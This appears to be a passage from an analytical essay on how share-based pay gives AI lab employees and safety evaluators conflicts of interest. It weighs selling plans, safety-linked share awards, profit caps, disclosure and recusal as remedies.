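Shares can carry voting rights as well as financial value. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, discussed this in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, when he left his philanthropy to work on AI risk at a think tank. When a reader asked whether he would reduce his conflict of interest, he replied that the decision was his wife's, that her shares had important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she sold them. Under the structure Anthropic adopted for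 its listing, the founders need few shares to keep their joint control, so keeping votes is now a weaker reason for them to hold the rest of their shares.

The timing of share sales creates another conflict. An evaluator who finds a serious fault might want to sell before reporting it, which could be illegal, or delay the report until a lock-up ends. A preset selling plan reduces this temptation because the employee fixes the dates and amounts in advance. 董 reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* that in July 2026 Anthropic was considering such plans for all staff, mainly to prevent insider trading and spread out sales, but had not decided.

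An employee who sold a twelfth of their vested shares each month would have sold half of them after six months, but would still be exposed to the share price through their unvested shares. With a $1 million grant that vests evenly over four years, someone who sold every share as it vested would still have $750,000 in unvested shares after the first year.

### Shares that depend on safety results

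A lab could keep paying in equity but make the number of shares depend on safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which typically deliver a variable number of shares after three years. Employees would receive more if the lab met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened.

Suppose an employee will receive between 5,000 and 15,000 shares, depending on how well their lab meets its safety goals. If the lab meets the goals and the share price stays at $83, the award is worth $1.245 million. If the lab misses them but a hasty release raises the price by 20%, the award is worth $498,000, or about $750,000 less. But if the employee also owns $44 million in ordinary shares, the hasty release adds $8.8 million to the value of those shares. The award could change their incentives only if it replaced most of their ordinary equity.

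Someone would also have to measure safety. Boards usually decide executives' awards, but a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests using an outside body like the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust together, so the people receiving the awards could have power over the body judging their performance.

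A referee also depends on what employees report. If every recorded accident cut each recipient's award by 1,000 shares, reporting one would cost each of them $83,000 at the listing price. Staff might then report fewer accidents, which would make the lab look safer.

These awards would also have the same timing problem as ordinary shares. A lab can often detect bias in a model within three years, but a more dangerous failure might appear only after the awards have vested.

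Longer vesting would keep employees' pay at risk from harm that emerges later, but recruits would value the pay less. Someone who discounts future money by 15% a year would value $1 million at about $658,000 if it arrived in three years and $247,000 if it arrived in ten. The lab would have to promise about 2.7 times as much to make the later award equally attractive. Longer vesting would also make it more expensive for objectors to resign.

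Replies to Scholl included two other ways to tie pay to results. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI greatly and safely improved the world. The other was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then give them a huge prize. That plan would exclude anyone who needed a salary, and correct warnings about unlikely dangers would rarely earn the prize.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also describes bonds that could finance cash pay. Investors would lend at low interest, and their bonds would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission. If these new shares equalled 5% of the existing ones, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose about $2 million. Investors willing to accept a low return may be hard to find, and someone would again have to judge whether the company had abandoned its mission.

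### Limits on profit

OpenAI used to cap returns on investors' and employees' equity. Its first investors could make up to 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted the caps to spread its gains widely and to make investors and staff care less about maximising profit. It dropped them in its 2025 restructuring, arguing that donations and capped profits could not raise enough money for its research.

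A cap changes an employee's incentives only when the share price is high enough to reach it. The March 2025 grant at Anthropic had grown 24-fold by the listing, so a cap at 100 times the grant's original value would have made no difference. With a cap at 20 times, the employee would have had $20 million, and a 10% fall in the price would have cost them nothing. Someone hired in May 2026 would have been far below either cap.

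The legal scholar Weiss argued in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that such caps often fail. Large technology companies invest partly to gain early access to technology or sell computing power, and a cap on their shares does not limit those benefits. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% ranked financial returns above these strategic aims. The criticism applies less to ordinary employees, most of whom can profit from a lab's success mainly through their equity.

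Weiss also argues that a cap can make owners oppose safety measures. In one example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million. Each owner receives half the company's value or the cap, whichever is smaller.

| Cap on one owner's payout | Payout without the feature | Average payout with it | Change |
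|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | -$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, the owner bears half of any loss but receives none of the gain, so they oppose the feature unless they care enough about safety for its own sake. With a $5 million cap, they have nothing to lose, so even a slight concern for safety would lead them to support it.

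For the same reason, the owner with the $50 million cap would also oppose a reckless release that had an equal chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. A cap near the current value therefore discourages gambles of every kind, so its effect on safety depends on whether the cautious choice or the hasty one is the gamble.

### Disclosure and stepping aside

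Disclosing an employee's financial interest doesn't remove it, but lets others allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was high, and they inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this than when it was kept secret. Participants allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and did worse than without the disclosure.

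Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned listeners, or may have expected listeners to discount their advice. Suppose an evaluator with shares believes a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. They might report 4% without disclosing the shares, but 2% after disclosing them. A manager who added one point to correct for bias would then plan for a 3% risk, which is lower than the 4% they would have heard without the disclosure. Publishing the test results as well would let others check the estimate instead of guessing how biased it was.

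Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said he would recuse himself when the company's business might overlap with that of Sierra, his own AI company. A lab could not apply this rule to everyone who owns its shares, because almost nobody who understood the model would be left to judge it.

Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company, which would let them avoid this conflict. But Weiss warns that outsiders may lack technical knowledge, so they could miss a danger or block a safe product because they distrust the insiders who call it safe. Weiss thinks entrepreneurs may sometimes make better decisions despite their financial interest, especially when a risk is hard to understand without technical skill.

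Outside evaluators could supply some of that skill without owning the lab's shares. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators embedded in the company. They would still have a conflict of interest if the lab chose and paid them, as companies do with their auditors.
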